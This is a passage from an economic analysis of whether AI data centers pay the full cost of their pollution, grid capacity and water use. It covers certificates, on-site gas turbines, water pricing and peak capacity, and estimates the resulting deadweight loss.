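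Damage per kilowatt-hour also varies by location. Among the ten states with the most damage, Muller's figures range from 6.6 cents in Oregon to 15.2 cents in Iowa. emLab's *Mapping the environmental costs of U.S. data centers*, a university project that uses marginal rates, attributes 97 percent of the expected growth in damage from 2024 to 2030 to the industry's size and only 3 percent to shifts in where it builds. The researchers conclude that policies nudging data centers toward other places would do little. But their calculation uses the sites that developers have chosen, so it doesn't test what would happen if a price on pollution led developers to choose very different ones.

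### Certificates and clean-power contracts

Big technology companies often say they run on renewable energy, usually meaning that they buy enough certificates or contracts to match their electricity use over a year. A renewable energy certificate represents one megawatt-hour from a wind, solar or similar plant, and the plant's owner can sell it separately from the electricity. A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract for a particular plant's output. With either one, the data center still draws electricity from the grid, so the effect on emissions depends on whether the purchase changes what power plants do.

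Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, focus on timing. They define a "timing wedge" as

*W* = E[(*ℓ* − *m*)⁺],

where *ℓ* is the data center's load in a given hour, *m* is the clean power delivered to it in that hour, and the plus sign means that only hours with a shortfall count. E stands for the average over all hours. A company can buy as much clean power as it uses over the year and still have a large wedge.

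A company can call itself 100 percent renewable even if two-thirds of its electricity comes at times when the solar farm it buys from produces nothing. For example, its data center might draw 100 megawatts around the clock, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, and the company might buy the output of a solar farm that produces 300 megawatts for eight hours, also 2,400 megawatt-hours. During those eight hours the data center uses 800 megawatt-hours and the other 1,600 go to other customers. During the remaining 16 hours the data center takes 1,600 megawatt-hours from the grid.

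Golden and colleagues count all of that shortfall as a source of emissions, but the solar power that goes to other customers can replace gas in the daytime. Carbon dioxide does the same harm at any hour, so a cut at noon can offset a rise at midnight. Suppose one more megawatt-hour adds 0.5 tons of emissions while the sun shines and 0.7 tons at other times.

| Case | Added emissions per day |
|---|---|
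| Data center without a solar contract | 1,520 tons |
| Contract for a solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built | 320 tons |
| Contract for a solar farm that would have existed anyway | 1,520 tons |
| Contract for an additional farm where the grid already has surplus solar at midday | 1,120 tons |

In this example, timing alone accounts for 320 tons, while buying from a farm that would have existed anyway leaves all 1,520 tons. Timing matters more as solar power spreads, because additional midday solar then replaces less fossil fuel.

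Economists call a clean power plant additional if it exists only because of the purchase. Additionality is hard to prove, and certificates from plants already running are especially weak evidence of it, since their price is usually well below what a new plant costs to build. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about contracts, noting that a buyer of renewable output may just take it from other customers.

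Under a popular proposal, customers could claim to use clean power only if it came from a new plant nearby that produced it in the same hour they used it. Dunkle Werner and Levinson show that even these rules don't guarantee that a claim reduces emissions. They examined clean plants that the industry was expected to build anyway, which will supply about 7 percent of American electricity in 2030 under a strict version of the rules. A customer who claims that power still causes 69 to 100 percent of the emissions of a customer who makes no claim.

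The rules can work if demand for qualifying power exceeds what developers would build anyway, because buyers must then pay for additional plants. Large technology companies could push demand that far. In Smith and colleagues' central projection, data centers use 11.8 percent of American electricity in 2030, more than the 7 percent that would qualify. Some of the plants data center companies paid for would therefore have to be additional if the whole industry insisted on all three conditions, but almost none would be if it accepted annual certificates from old wind farms.

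Golden and colleagues also used grid data to compare areas near AI data centers with similar areas before and after the release of large models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2. They found that fossil-fuel plants near the data centers produced more electricity, which fits the view that corporate purchases have not eliminated the emissions. The size of the effect is unclear. The paper puts it at hundreds of gigawatt-hours in one passage and at the scale of terawatt-hours in another, and it relies mainly on release dates because companies seldom disclose when and where they train models. In the paper's theory, on-site renewable plants with batteries lead to the most new clean capacity and certificates lead to almost none, but the researchers caution that their data do not establish this ranking.

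### Gas turbines at the data center

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. By mid-2026 they had proposed 189 gigawatts of gas plants to supply American data centers directly, nearly twice as much as six months earlier, according to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Muller's estimate covers only grid power, so it leaves out pollution from these plants.

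The best-known case is xAI, now part of SpaceX, which powers its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines' total capacity grew to about 1.8 gigawatts by July 2026. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year.

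Qiang and colleagues used satellite readings to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, around the site. They compared April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the two previous years. Within five kilometers of the turbines, nitrogen dioxide rose by about half relative to the surrounding area, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the country since 2020. The increase shifted with the wind and grew as the company added turbines. Two ordinary power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase.

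About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, and 76 percent are Black. The researchers calculate that fine particles formed from the turbines' estimated nitrogen oxide emissions cause 4.4 deaths a year, with damage valued at $49 million. More than 80 percent of that damage is outside Mississippi. The calculated number of deaths nearly doubles with a different estimate of how particles affect health. Neither figure includes ozone, soot or childhood asthma.

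Selective catalytic reduction, a system that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust, would prevent about 88 percent of the deaths. Turbines without it produced 78 percent of the fleet's electricity and 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides. On a new turbine, the system prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost over 30 years. It costs more than the damage it prevents if regulators count only one or two years at a site, or if Mississippi counts only harm to its own residents, even over 30 years. In Memphis, the local permit for xAI's first data center requires the system on 15 turbines.

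Per megawatt-hour, the on-site gas fleet does about as much harm as grid power when Qiang and colleagues count nitrogen oxides, sulfur dioxide and soot. The fleet's nitrogen oxides do 3.6 times as much harm as the grid's, but the grid still includes coal plants, which also emit sulfur dioxide and soot. With the exhaust controls on every turbine, the fleet would do less harm than the grid.

Even here, the larger cost is probably from carbon dioxide, which the exhaust controls don't remove. The researchers' emission figures imply that the fleet generates about 5 terawatt-hours a year, so the $49 million comes to about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. An average gas plant causes about 8 cents of climate damage per kilowatt-hour at $190 a ton, and simple turbines burn more fuel than average. On that basis, the fleet's climate damage would exceed $400 million a year.

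Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, that emails from regulators showed xAI had installed 59 turbines without permits. At the end of October, a federal judge ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and allowed a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to continue, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

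Bove cites a study for a Virginia conservation group that put the health damage from one data center that generates its own electricity at $53 million to $99 million a year. Most data centers also keep emergency diesel generators. Without pollution controls, these emit about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as a gas plant that also lacks controls, based on the emission factors in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*. The generators normally run for a few hours a year, but in July 2026 a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 3.8 gigawatts of data centers to switch to backup power at once.

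### Where power plants already pay for carbon

In the European Union, power plants must hand over an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the total number of allowances, and companies trade them. At €75 a ton, roughly the price in 2025, allowances add about 3.3 euro cents per kilowatt-hour to an average gas plant's costs. When a gas plant sets the wholesale price, a data center that buys at that price pays the extra amount on all its electricity, including electricity from wind or nuclear plants.

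The cap matters more than the price because, if the cap is fixed and companies use every allowance, a new data center can't raise overall emissions. Its demand makes allowances more expensive until another power plant or factory cuts its emissions by the same amount, so the data center's owner in effect pays someone else to pollute less. One more kilowatt-hour then causes no additional climate damage, even though the €75 allowance price is far below Muller's $190. This doesn't establish whether the EU has set the cap low enough.

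In practice the cap is not completely fixed. The EU has canceled some surplus allowances under a formula based on how many unused allowances companies hold. If a data center's demand uses up allowances that the EU would otherwise have canceled, total emissions rise. Politicians may also loosen a cap that becomes too expensive. And the cap covers only greenhouse gases, so people near a power plant that runs more may breathe dirtier air.

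China's carbon market, by contrast, has given power plants allowances in proportion to the electricity they produce, which rewards cleaner plants but lets total emissions grow with demand. A data center there can therefore raise emissions even though the plants that supply it are in the market.

The United States has no national carbon price. California, Washington and a group of northeastern states cap emissions from power plants, but Texas does not. The northeastern program, unlike those in California and Washington, does not require allowances for electricity imported from other states. If a data center in one of the northeastern states draws power from a plant in a neighboring state without a cap, that plant needs no allowance, and emissions rise. Muller does not deduct what plants have already paid for allowances, so his total overstates the unpaid damage in the capped states. However,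 plants paid little or nothing for allowances for most of the electricity in his estimate.

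## Whether data centers pay the full cost of water

Data centers usually pay for the water they use, unlike the pollution they cause. Most large American data centers buy treated water from a local utility. The water for one chat prompt would cost almost nothing even at a very high price, so the costs they can impose on other people are mainly local. A town may need new pipes and treatment plants to meet demand on a few hot days a year, or its river or aquifer may already be running short.

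### Water withdrawn and water consumed

A data center withdraws water from a source and consumes the part it doesn't return, mostly through evaporation. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compiles records for 65 sites around the world. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day (a gallon is 3.8 liters), and the largest withdrew 3.9 million. A typical site consumed 74 percent of what it withdrew. American public water systems consume about 12 percent on average, because homes and offices return most of their water through the sewers (Han, Li and colleagues, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, 2026).

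Power plants also consume water, which adds to a data center's indirect use. The most widely used national estimate, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), puts direct consumption in 2023 at about 66 billion liters (17.4 billion gallons) and indirect consumption at about 800 billion liters (211 billion gallons). Direct consumption tripled from 2014 to 2023, based on figures in the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem*.

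In their 2026 update, Smith and colleagues revised the laboratory's electricity figures but not its water figures. Han and colleagues calculate from company reports that direct consumption in 2024 was between 73 and 86 billion liters.

### Why two national totals differ so much

Berkeley's figures add up to about 625 million gallons a day. The writer Andy Masley gives 200 to 250 million for the same year in a widely shared post, *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*. Both totals include roughly 50 million gallons a day that evaporate at the data centers themselves, so the difference comes from the power plants.

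Masley cites an average of 4.52 liters of water per kilowatt-hour for the power plants that supply data centers, but his national total implies only 1.2 to 1.6 liters. He doesn't show how he calculated the total. Elsewhere in the post, he halves a similar Berkeley figure to about 2 liters because it has "a few weird assumptions".

Hydroelectric dams probably explain most of the gap. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) points out that Berkeley counts evaporation from their reservoirs. Other federal estimates cover only plants that generate electricity from steam, and average about 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. If such plants supply four-fifths of data centers' electricity and the remaining sources use no water, the national total would be about 230 million gallons a day, which is within Masley's range. A Harvard estimate for 472 large data centers, described in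 the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), is about 217 million gallons a day.

The lower total is the better guide to marginal cost. A reservoir loses about as much water to evaporation whether or not a data center opens, and a dam can't produce more electricity than its river allows, so other plants meet most of the extra demand. Wind and solar plants consume almost no water, while a new nuclear plant with a cooling tower would consume about 2 liters per kilowatt-hour, based on a figure from the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy.

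Jonathan Koomey, who worked on the Berkeley report, told Undark that he increasingly favors leaving indirect water out of data centers' totals because people rarely count it for other industries. Leaving it out would make comparisons fairer but wouldn't remove the cost. If a power plant pays too little for scarce river water, its electricity is too cheap for every customer, including data centers.

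### What a water bill leaves out

American businesses pay an average of about $5.56 per 1,000 gallons for water, according to federal figures that Masley cites. The money covers treatment, pumping, pipes and staff. Water utilities usually use average-cost pricing, as electric utilities do.

The water itself is often free to whoever has the right to take it. According to ITIF, western states generally give priority to the user who claimed the water first, while eastern states let landowners along a river make "reasonable" use of it. Under either rule, users pay nothing for leaving less water for everyone else. Koomey told Undark that the rules and prices reflect "a previous reality" in which water was less scarce.

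Where water is plentiful, the bill may leave out nothing important. Where users are overdrawing a river or aquifer, the efficient price is

*p* = *c* + *s*,

where *c* is the marginal cost of treating and delivering the water, and *s* is its scarcity value, which is what the water would have been worth to the person who goes without it. If a data center's use of another 1,000 gallons costs a farmer downstream $3 in lost income, *s* is $3.

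Using water from an aquifer may deprive someone decades from now. Suppose a town can deliver groundwater for $2 per 1,000 gallons, but the aquifer will run out in 20 years, after which water from a distant river will cost the town $10. Each 1,000 gallons used today will then cost the town an extra $8 in 20 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that $8 is worth $4.43 today, so the efficient price is $6.43. A utility that charges $5.56 to recover its fixed costs would come fairly close by accident, while one that charges $2 would encourage far too much use.

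A company with its own well may pay only for the electricity to run the pump. If its pumping lowers the water table below 100 household wells that each cost $15,000 to deepen, the neighbors bear a cost of $1.5 million. Han and colleagues find that data centers rarely use their own wells, but the utilities that supply them may draw on the same aquifers as household wells.

Low prices may help explain why companies build in dry places. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis, which found that two-thirds of the data centers built or planned since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. Masley objects that Bloomberg's map counts data centers rather than the water they use, and classifies northern Virginia as highly stressed.

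But even a correct price might have little effect on where companies build. DRI, a research institute in Nevada, projects that after eight years of construction, data centers' cooling water would cost between $551,000 and $4.09 million a year, while their electricity would cost more than $2.8 billion. DRI based its water costs on a price of about 34 cents per 1,000 gallons. At $10 per 1,000 gallons, the largest projected volume would cost about $122 million, or about 4 percent of the electricity bill.

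### The water for a million prompts

At Google's figure of 0.26 milliliters per prompt, a million prompts evaporate 260 liters of water at the data center, or about 69 gallons. That much water costs 38 cents at the average commercial rate. The same amount of desalinated seawater, one of the most expensive sources a city can use, would cost 78 cents at $3 per 1,000 liters.

Including the water used by power plants raises the amount to about 690 liters, at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, and the cost to about $2. By comparison, a million short prompts cost about $560 at GPT-5.6 Luna's list price, and pollution from their electricity does about $30 of damage.

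Agents use more water, but the cost is still small. If one person's coding agents use 1,100 kilowatt-hours a year, the data center would evaporate about 1,200 liters of water, worth roughly $3.50 at the same desalination price. Adding a charge for water scarcity would therefore hardly change how much people use AI.

A price per liter can still leave out a large cost. Desalination is little help to an inland town, and the price of an average liter does not reflect whether a treatment plant can supply enough water on the hottest afternoon of the year.

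### Capacity for the hottest days

Water utilities, like electric utilities, build for peak demand. Many data centers need little or no cooling water for most of the year but a lot during a heat wave. Han and colleagues divide each user's water use on its peak day by its average daily use. The ratio is usually 1.5 to 2.5 for a public water system's other customers and 3 to 10 for data centers. They estimate a ratio of at least 6.45 for one data center near Des Moines, Iowa.

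An extreme case is a planned site in Wisconsin that *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) identifies as Microsoft's. The water request for the site is 700,000 gallons a day at peak, about 30 times its expected average use of 23,000. A year's water would cost about $47,000 at the average commercial rate. Han and colleagues estimate that new water capacity costs $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day, which puts the capacity for this site at $7 million to $28 million. If the yearly cost is a tenth of that, as in the earlier example of a power line, it would be $700,000 to $2.8 million, and an ordinary water bill would cover less than 7 percent of it.

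If the utility already has spare capacity that nobody else needs, the added cost is much smaller. But capacity a town has promised to a data center isn't available to a new factory or housing development, even on days when the data center doesn't use it. Masley rightly criticizes reporters for treating a permit's maximum as a data center's everyday use, but the maximum is still what matters when deciding how large a treatment plant to build.

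Han and colleagues estimate that data centers nationwide will need between 697 million and 1.45 billion gallons a day of new water capacity from 2024 to 2030 if they don't become more efficient. New York City uses about a billion gallons on an average day. The capacity would be worth $7 billion to $58 billion, although some of it may already exist. If water use per unit of computing falls by 10 percent a year, the need drops to between 227 and 604 million gallons a day.

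The AI industry could easily afford the water capacity it needs, but a small town's other customers would find it much harder to pay for. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of computing equipment needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day outside the hottest climates. If capacity costs $25 million per million gallons a day, and a tenth of that is paid each year, it adds 0.1 to 0.7 cents to each kilowatt-hour used by equipment that runs constantly.

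### Who pays for the waterworks

The table shows three places where data centers have reserved water capacity, using figures from Han and colleagues.

| Place and company | Capacity, gallons a day | Cost of works | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leesburg, Virginia (Microsoft) | About 640,000 | $25 million | Microsoft |
| Botetourt County, Virginia (Google) | 2 million at first, up to 8 million | About $300 million | Google, according to local plans |
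| Lebanon, Indiana (Meta) | 8 million by 2031 | About $270 million, as a share of larger projects | A state fund finances the new water supply; Meta's final share is unclear |

Leesburg's water system had enough capacity overall, but the data center still required improvements to water and sewer services. Microsoft agreed to pay for them so that other customers would not have to.

In Lebanon, Indiana, the state is promoting a new industrial district that needs 25 million gallons more water a day, at a cost of $560 million. Meta has reserved 32 percent of that supply, or about $180 million of the cost, and part of an expanded sewage plant. Its contract is based on average use of 4 million gallons a day, but Han and colleagues expect no more than 1.27 million, based on Meta's other sites. At the average commercial rate, 1.27 million gallons a day would cost $2.6 million a year, about a seventh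 of the yearly cost of Meta's share of the new supply. Meta would cover the rest only if its contract requires it to pay for the capacity it has reserved.

In the Botetourt case, Google could pay for all the construction and still not cover the cost of scarcity to others. According to county records, expanding the supply to 8 million gallons a day will leave less water for other communities and hinder their development. The water authority will also have to find new sources decades earlier than it had planned.

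In Newton County, Georgia, a developer requested about 6 million gallons of water a day, more than the county could supply. Local water rates, which usually rise about 2 percent a year, may rise 33 percent over two years to pay for upgrades that serve new industry and future growth. Masley replies that the Meta data center already there uses only about 2 percent of the county's water, and that a drug factory and a planned car factory are also large users. He acknowledges that the water authority cites a second Meta campus as one reason for speeding up the work. Data centers therefore seem responsible for part of the increase, but nobody has calculated how much.

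Newton County also became known for household wells that ran dry near the Meta site. Masley points out that the news reports attributed the problem to sediment from the construction of the data center, which had not yet begun operating. This harmed the neighbors, but a charge on cooling water would not have prevented it.

### Saving water or saving electricity

An evaporative system cools a data center by letting water evaporate. A dry system blows outside air over something like a large car radiator. Dry cooling alone can't cool the equipment below the outside air temperature, but evaporation can unless the air is saturated with moisture. On hot days, a dry system needs more power for fans and often for mechanical chillers.

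Evaporative cooling reduces electricity use by 10 to 35 percent in peak summer conditions, according to company figures that Han and colleagues cite. The saving over a whole year is smaller. One company runs two data centers in Nevada, and the one that relies mainly on dry cooling uses 6 to 10 percent more energy than the other for the same amount of computing.

The choice between evaporative and dry cooling depends on the prices of water and electricity. Suppose evaporative cooling uses 1.6 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour that the computers use and saves 0.08 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the saving is worth 0.56 cents. The water costs 0.24 cents at the average commercial rate, so the company chooses evaporative cooling. It would switch to dry cooling only if water cost more than about $13 per 1,000 gallons.

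If the water's full cost, including scarcity, were $20 per 1,000 gallons, evaporation would still be the better choice, because electricity is also underpriced. Adding 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for pollution raises the value of the electricity saved to 1.36 cents, so evaporation remains better until water costs about $32. A town that raised its water price to $20 while pollution remained unpriced would push the company toward dry cooling, which in this example does more harm overall.

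The electricity saving also comes when the grid is under the most strain. Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts of computing equipment reduces the power capacity a data center needs by 30 megawatts. Building that much generation would cost $37 million to $71 million, while the water capacity would cost $12.5 million to $62.5 million. But the 30 megawatts is double the direct saving, to account for reserve capacity. Without that doubling, the generation would cost half as much, and the water system would be cheaper only toward the low end of its range.

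New equipment may make the choice easier. ITIF reports that Nvidia's Rubin systems can run with cooling liquid at up to 113°F, warm enough for dry coolers to work in most weather. Microsoft has also designed data centers that use no water for cooling. Meta's servers in Lebanon will use a closed loop of liquid, but the company has still reserved 8 million gallons of water a day because it plans to cool that liquid by evaporation on the hottest days.

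A lack of water capacity can also shift the burden to the grid unnoticed. Data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, mostly use dry cooling, and their peak withdrawal in 2024 was only 10.9 million gallons a day. Han and colleagues estimate that it would have been 20 to 50 million if they had all used evaporative cooling, but the local utility had less than 30 million available in 2022. Their low water use partly reflects this limit on supply, though it looks like conservation, and dry cooling makes them use more electricity.

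### Masley's argument and the replies

Masley argues that the national alarm over AI's water use is unfounded. By his count, all American data centers accounted for about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023, and AI for only about a fifth of that. Using Berkeley's larger total would raise the data centers' share to about 0.5 percent, so the disagreement over dams does little to weaken his case. His criticism also led the journalist Karen Hao to correct a figure in her book.

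Masley also argues that a desert city that wants jobs and tax revenue should prefer data centers to most other large users of water. Data centers across Arizona were expected to use 905 million gallons in 2025, while golf courses in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, use 29 billion gallons a year. He calculates that data centers there bring in 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as golf courses. As with electricity, a new customer can also lower everyone's rates. Masley cites research in which a 1 percent increase in a utility's output reduces its cost per gallon by 0.16 percent.

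Han and colleagues reply that comparisons with golf courses and hamburgers ignore differences in the kind of water used. Only 7 to 9 percent of the water used on American golf courses comes from municipal drinking water. About 98 percent of the water used to produce animal products goes into growing feed, and much of that water is rain. Three-quarters of the water that Cooley and Shimabuku recorded at data centers was drinkable. Han and colleagues project that data centers could account for 4 to 7 percent of consumption from American public water systems in 2030 if they don't become more efficient.

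Masley answers that treating fresh water is cheap, often about $1 per 1,000 gallons. That addresses the cost of treatment but not the cost of capacity. The research on falling costs describes utilities that sell more water. But a data center that reserves 30 times its average use requires a utility to build much more capacity while bringing in little additional revenue, so rates for other customers can rise unless the data center pays for the capacity separately.

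Fengqi You, the Cornell researcher who studied the division of grid costs, told Undark that water is not a nationwide crisis in the near term, but that new AI data centers will be a big problem in places already short of it. Koomey said that people exaggerate computing's environmental effects, but that each proposed site needs its own evaluation. Masley is right that individuals have little reason to worry about the water used to produce a chatbot's answer, and he accepts that data centers need careful local planning. But his national percentages are much less useful to a town that has 2 million gallons a day to spare and a request for 6 million.

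### Why farms matter more than data centers

Crop irrigation accounts for about 43 percent of water withdrawals in the contiguous United States, and public water systems account for 14.5 percent. Farmers often pay much less per gallon than city customers. Some pay only for pumping, and others pay an irrigation district a low rate for delivery. Part of the difference is justified, because farms use untreated water and may lose their supply in a drought.

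The scarcity value of water should be the same for a data center and a farm if they take it from the same place at the same time. A gallon that evaporates from a hay field is as unavailable to people downstream as one that evaporates from a cooling tower. Charging only data centers for scarcity would therefore leave most of the overuse in place.

Trading water rights is one alternative. Suppose an acre-foot of water (about 326,000 gallons) earns a farmer $200 when used to grow hay, and a data center would pay up to $2,000 for it. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, and the data center pays at least what the water is worth in its next best use. But the sale should be based on water consumed, not water withdrawn. If the farmer withdraws 100 acre-feet and 40 of them flow back to the river, a data center that consumes 75 percent of its water can withdraw only 80 acre-feet without leaving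 less for users downstream.

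## How large the market distortion is

Pollution from the electricity that American data centers use does about $25 billion of damage a year. On simple assumptions, society would gain about $1.25 billion a year if the price of that electricity included the damage. The gain is smaller than the damage because it comes only from cutting computing that is worth less than its full cost, including the pollution damage. Most of the computing would still be worth its full cost and would continue.

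| Quantity | Yearly amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $25 billion | Damage to other people from all of the data centers' electricity |
| Cost shift | $5.1 billion | Grid costs linked to data centers that other customers paid in 2025, by the Cornell estimate |
| Deadweight loss | About $1.25 billion | Value lost on computing that is worth less than its full cost |

Adding these amounts together would be a mistake because the deadweight loss is already part of the total harm, and the cost shift moves money from one group of customers to another.

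### Calculating the loss

Suppose a government charges data centers the unpaid cost, *t*, on every kilowatt-hour, and some uses stop. A use that was barely worth the old price did almost *t* more harm than good, so society gains almost *t* when it stops. A use that was nearly worth the new price did almost as much good as harm, so stopping it gains almost nothing. If the values of these uses lie evenly between the two prices, the average gain is half of *t*, and the loss from the missing charge is

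*L* = ½ *t* Δ*Q*,

where Δ*Q* is the electricity that people would stop using. Roughly,

Δ*Q* = *Q* × *ε* × *s* × *t*/*p*,

where *Q* is current use, *p* is the price of electricity, *s* is electricity's share of the cost of computing, and *ε* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price of computing rises by 1 percent.

If data centers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity that causes another 10 cents of unpaid damage, charging them for the damage would double their electricity price. If electricity makes up 10 percent of the price of computing and the elasticity of demand is 1, computing would become 10 percent more expensive and its use would fall by 10 percent. Muller estimates that data centers use 250 terawatt-hours a year, so they would use 25 less. The damage would fall by $2.5 billion, but users would give up computing worth $1.25 billion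 more than it costs to supply, leaving a net gain of $1.25 billion. The other 225 terawatt-hours would still do $22.5 billion of damage, but data centers would now pay for it.

The loss grows with the square of the unpaid cost per unit, *t*, because a larger *t* raises both the number of units that should not be used and the average gain from avoiding each one. If *t* were 5 cents, the loss would be about $310 million, a quarter of the loss at 10 cents.

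### Electricity's share of the cost of computing

Two estimates for new AI data centers support the assumption of 10 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that buying a rack of 72 Nvidia chips and building its share of the data center costs $4.5 million, and that running it costs $190,000 a year, including $105,000 for electricity. If the equipment lasts five years, the total is about $1.09 million a year before interest, and electricity is just under 10 percent of that. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a megawatt running constantly costs $876,000 a year, which is also about 10 percent of the total.

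Electricity's share is smaller at market rents. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses a rent of $2.40 an hour for an H100 chip and an average draw of 7.3 kilowatts for an eight-chip server. The server earns $19.20 an hour. Its electricity costs 73 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, or about 4 percent of the rent, not counting cooling. Quiggin's assumption of a quarter for OpenAI looks too high by comparison.

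Electricity is an even smaller part of what many customers pay. It accounts for about 5 percent of the list price of a short prompt on OpenAI's cheapest model and less than 1 percent of the price of a typical coding-agent prompt. Users on flat-rate plans would pay nothing extra for another prompt, so a charge could reduce their use only if it led companies to tighten limits or switch to smaller models.

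### How much demand responds to price

The best evidence on how AI use responds to price comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared companies that host the same open model at different prices. When one of them raised its price by 10 percent, it served about 11 percent fewer tokens, an elasticity of 1.11. But its customers could use the same model on another host, so the response of the whole market must be smaller. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for some requests, partly on price, so not all of the response came from users' decisions.

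*State of AI* (2026) compares different models on the same marketplace and finds that a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This figure is almost certainly too low, because better models cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues' estimate was also lower, at 0.55, before they accounted for differences between models.

Older research on rented cloud computing gives similar elasticities. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, cites an estimate of 1.2 for 2013 and more recent ones of about 0.5 and 0.63 to 0.94. The long-run elasticity could be higher than any of these because businesses can take years to decide how to use AI, but nobody has measured it.

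The next table changes the assumptions, keeping the price of electricity at 10 cents.

| Case | Unpaid cost per kilowatt-hour | Electricity's share | Elasticity | Fall in use | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10 cents | 10% | 1 | 10% | $1.25 billion |
| Carbon at $50 a ton | 4 cents | 10% | 1 | 4% | $0.2 billion |
| Share based on chip rents | 10 cents | 4% | 1 | 4% | $0.5 billion |
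| Quiggin's share | 10 cents | 25% | 1 | 25% | $3.1 billion |
| Less responsive demand | 10 cents | 10% | 0.5 | 5% | $0.6 billion |
| All values low | 4 cents | 4% | 0.5 | 0.8% | $0.04 billion |
| All values high | 12 cents | 25% | 1.2 | 36% | $5.4 billion |

The last two rows are extreme cases, and the formula is only approximate for changes as large as 36 percent. Even the highest loss is less than a quarter of the total harm.

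AI accounts for only part of these amounts. According to Our World in Data, data centers use 5 percent of American electricity, and those that focus on AI probably use about 2 percent. That would make AI's share of the $1.25 billion about $500 million. Under the starting assumptions, the loss from all data centers would reach $3.2 billion in 2030 if they used 649 terawatt-hours that year, the Berkeley laboratory's central projection.

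### Cleaner power, other places and other hours

The formula treats the pollution from each kilowatt-hour as fixed, but a company can lower it by buying cleaner power, building where the grid is cleaner or running at cleaner times. The missing price removes the company's reason to do so, and this could be a larger loss than the one the formula measures.

Suppose data centers could get half of their 250 terawatt-hours from new clean plants for an extra 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each of those kilowatt-hours would avoid 10 cents of damage, for a net gain of 6 cents. The total gain would be $7.5 billion a year, six times the $1.25 billion gain from reduced use. Without a charge for pollution, a company that switched would pay the extra 4 cents and save nothing. The 4 cents is an invented figure, but switching would produce a larger gain than reduced use at any extra cost below 9 cents.

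Choosing a different location can bring similar reductions in damage. By Muller's figures, a kilowatt-hour of electricity does more than twice as much damage in Iowa as in Oregon. A company has no financial reason to consider that difference unless it pays for the pollution.

The hurry to build limits how much a charge would achieve. At the chip rent Newkirk and colleagues use, chips earn about $2.63 per kilowatt-hour, so opening a month late costs as much as paying a charge of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for more than two years. The researchers compared the cost of several ways to power a large AI data center across the United States. A grid connection was generally cheapest on energy cost alone. But they assumed that a system of solar panels and batteries takes two years to build, compared with four for a gas plant and up to five for a grid connection, so including the value of the lost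 time made solar and batteries cheapest in 85 percent of locations. With gas plants ready in three years, solar and batteries were still cheapest in 56 percent.

If that is right, many developers should choose clean power for its speed alone. But developers have proposed a huge amount of on-site gas generation, and turbines on trailers can arrive much sooner than assumed in the model, as they did for xAI. A pollution charge would influence developers' choices most where clean and dirty power are about equally quick to get.

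ITIF argues that companies could move many AI tasks to other hours or places if prices gave them a reason to. This is plausible for work that can wait, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight on servers that would otherwise be idle. But if the chips are busy all day, pausing them gives up $2.63 of computing to avoid 10 cents of damage, which is a bad trade for both the company and society.

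### Electricity prices that are too high and too low

Including fixed costs in American households' electricity rates makes the price too high, and leaving out pollution damage makes it too low. Borenstein and Bushnell measured both errors. On average, a household paid 11.5 cents for one more kilowatt-hour, which cost 3.7 cents to supply and caused 6.2 cents of pollution damage, with carbon valued at $50 a ton. The price was therefore 7.8 cents above the supplier's marginal cost but only 1.6 cents above the social marginal cost, which includes the pollution damage.

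Including fixed costs in the electricity price largely offset the failure to charge for pollution. Borenstein and Bushnell estimated the remaining deadweight loss at half a cent per kilowatt-hour. It would have been 2.3 cents if there had been no pollution, and 2.7 cents if the price had covered only the supplier's marginal cost. Prices were still far too high in California and too low in parts of the upper Midwest, where coal plants did more damage.

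Data centers probably underpay more often than households do, because many contribute less to fixed costs such as local wires, and some have negotiated discounts. Borenstein and Bushnell did not study commercial or industrial rates, which vary more by time of day and often include a separate charge for a customer's highest power draw.
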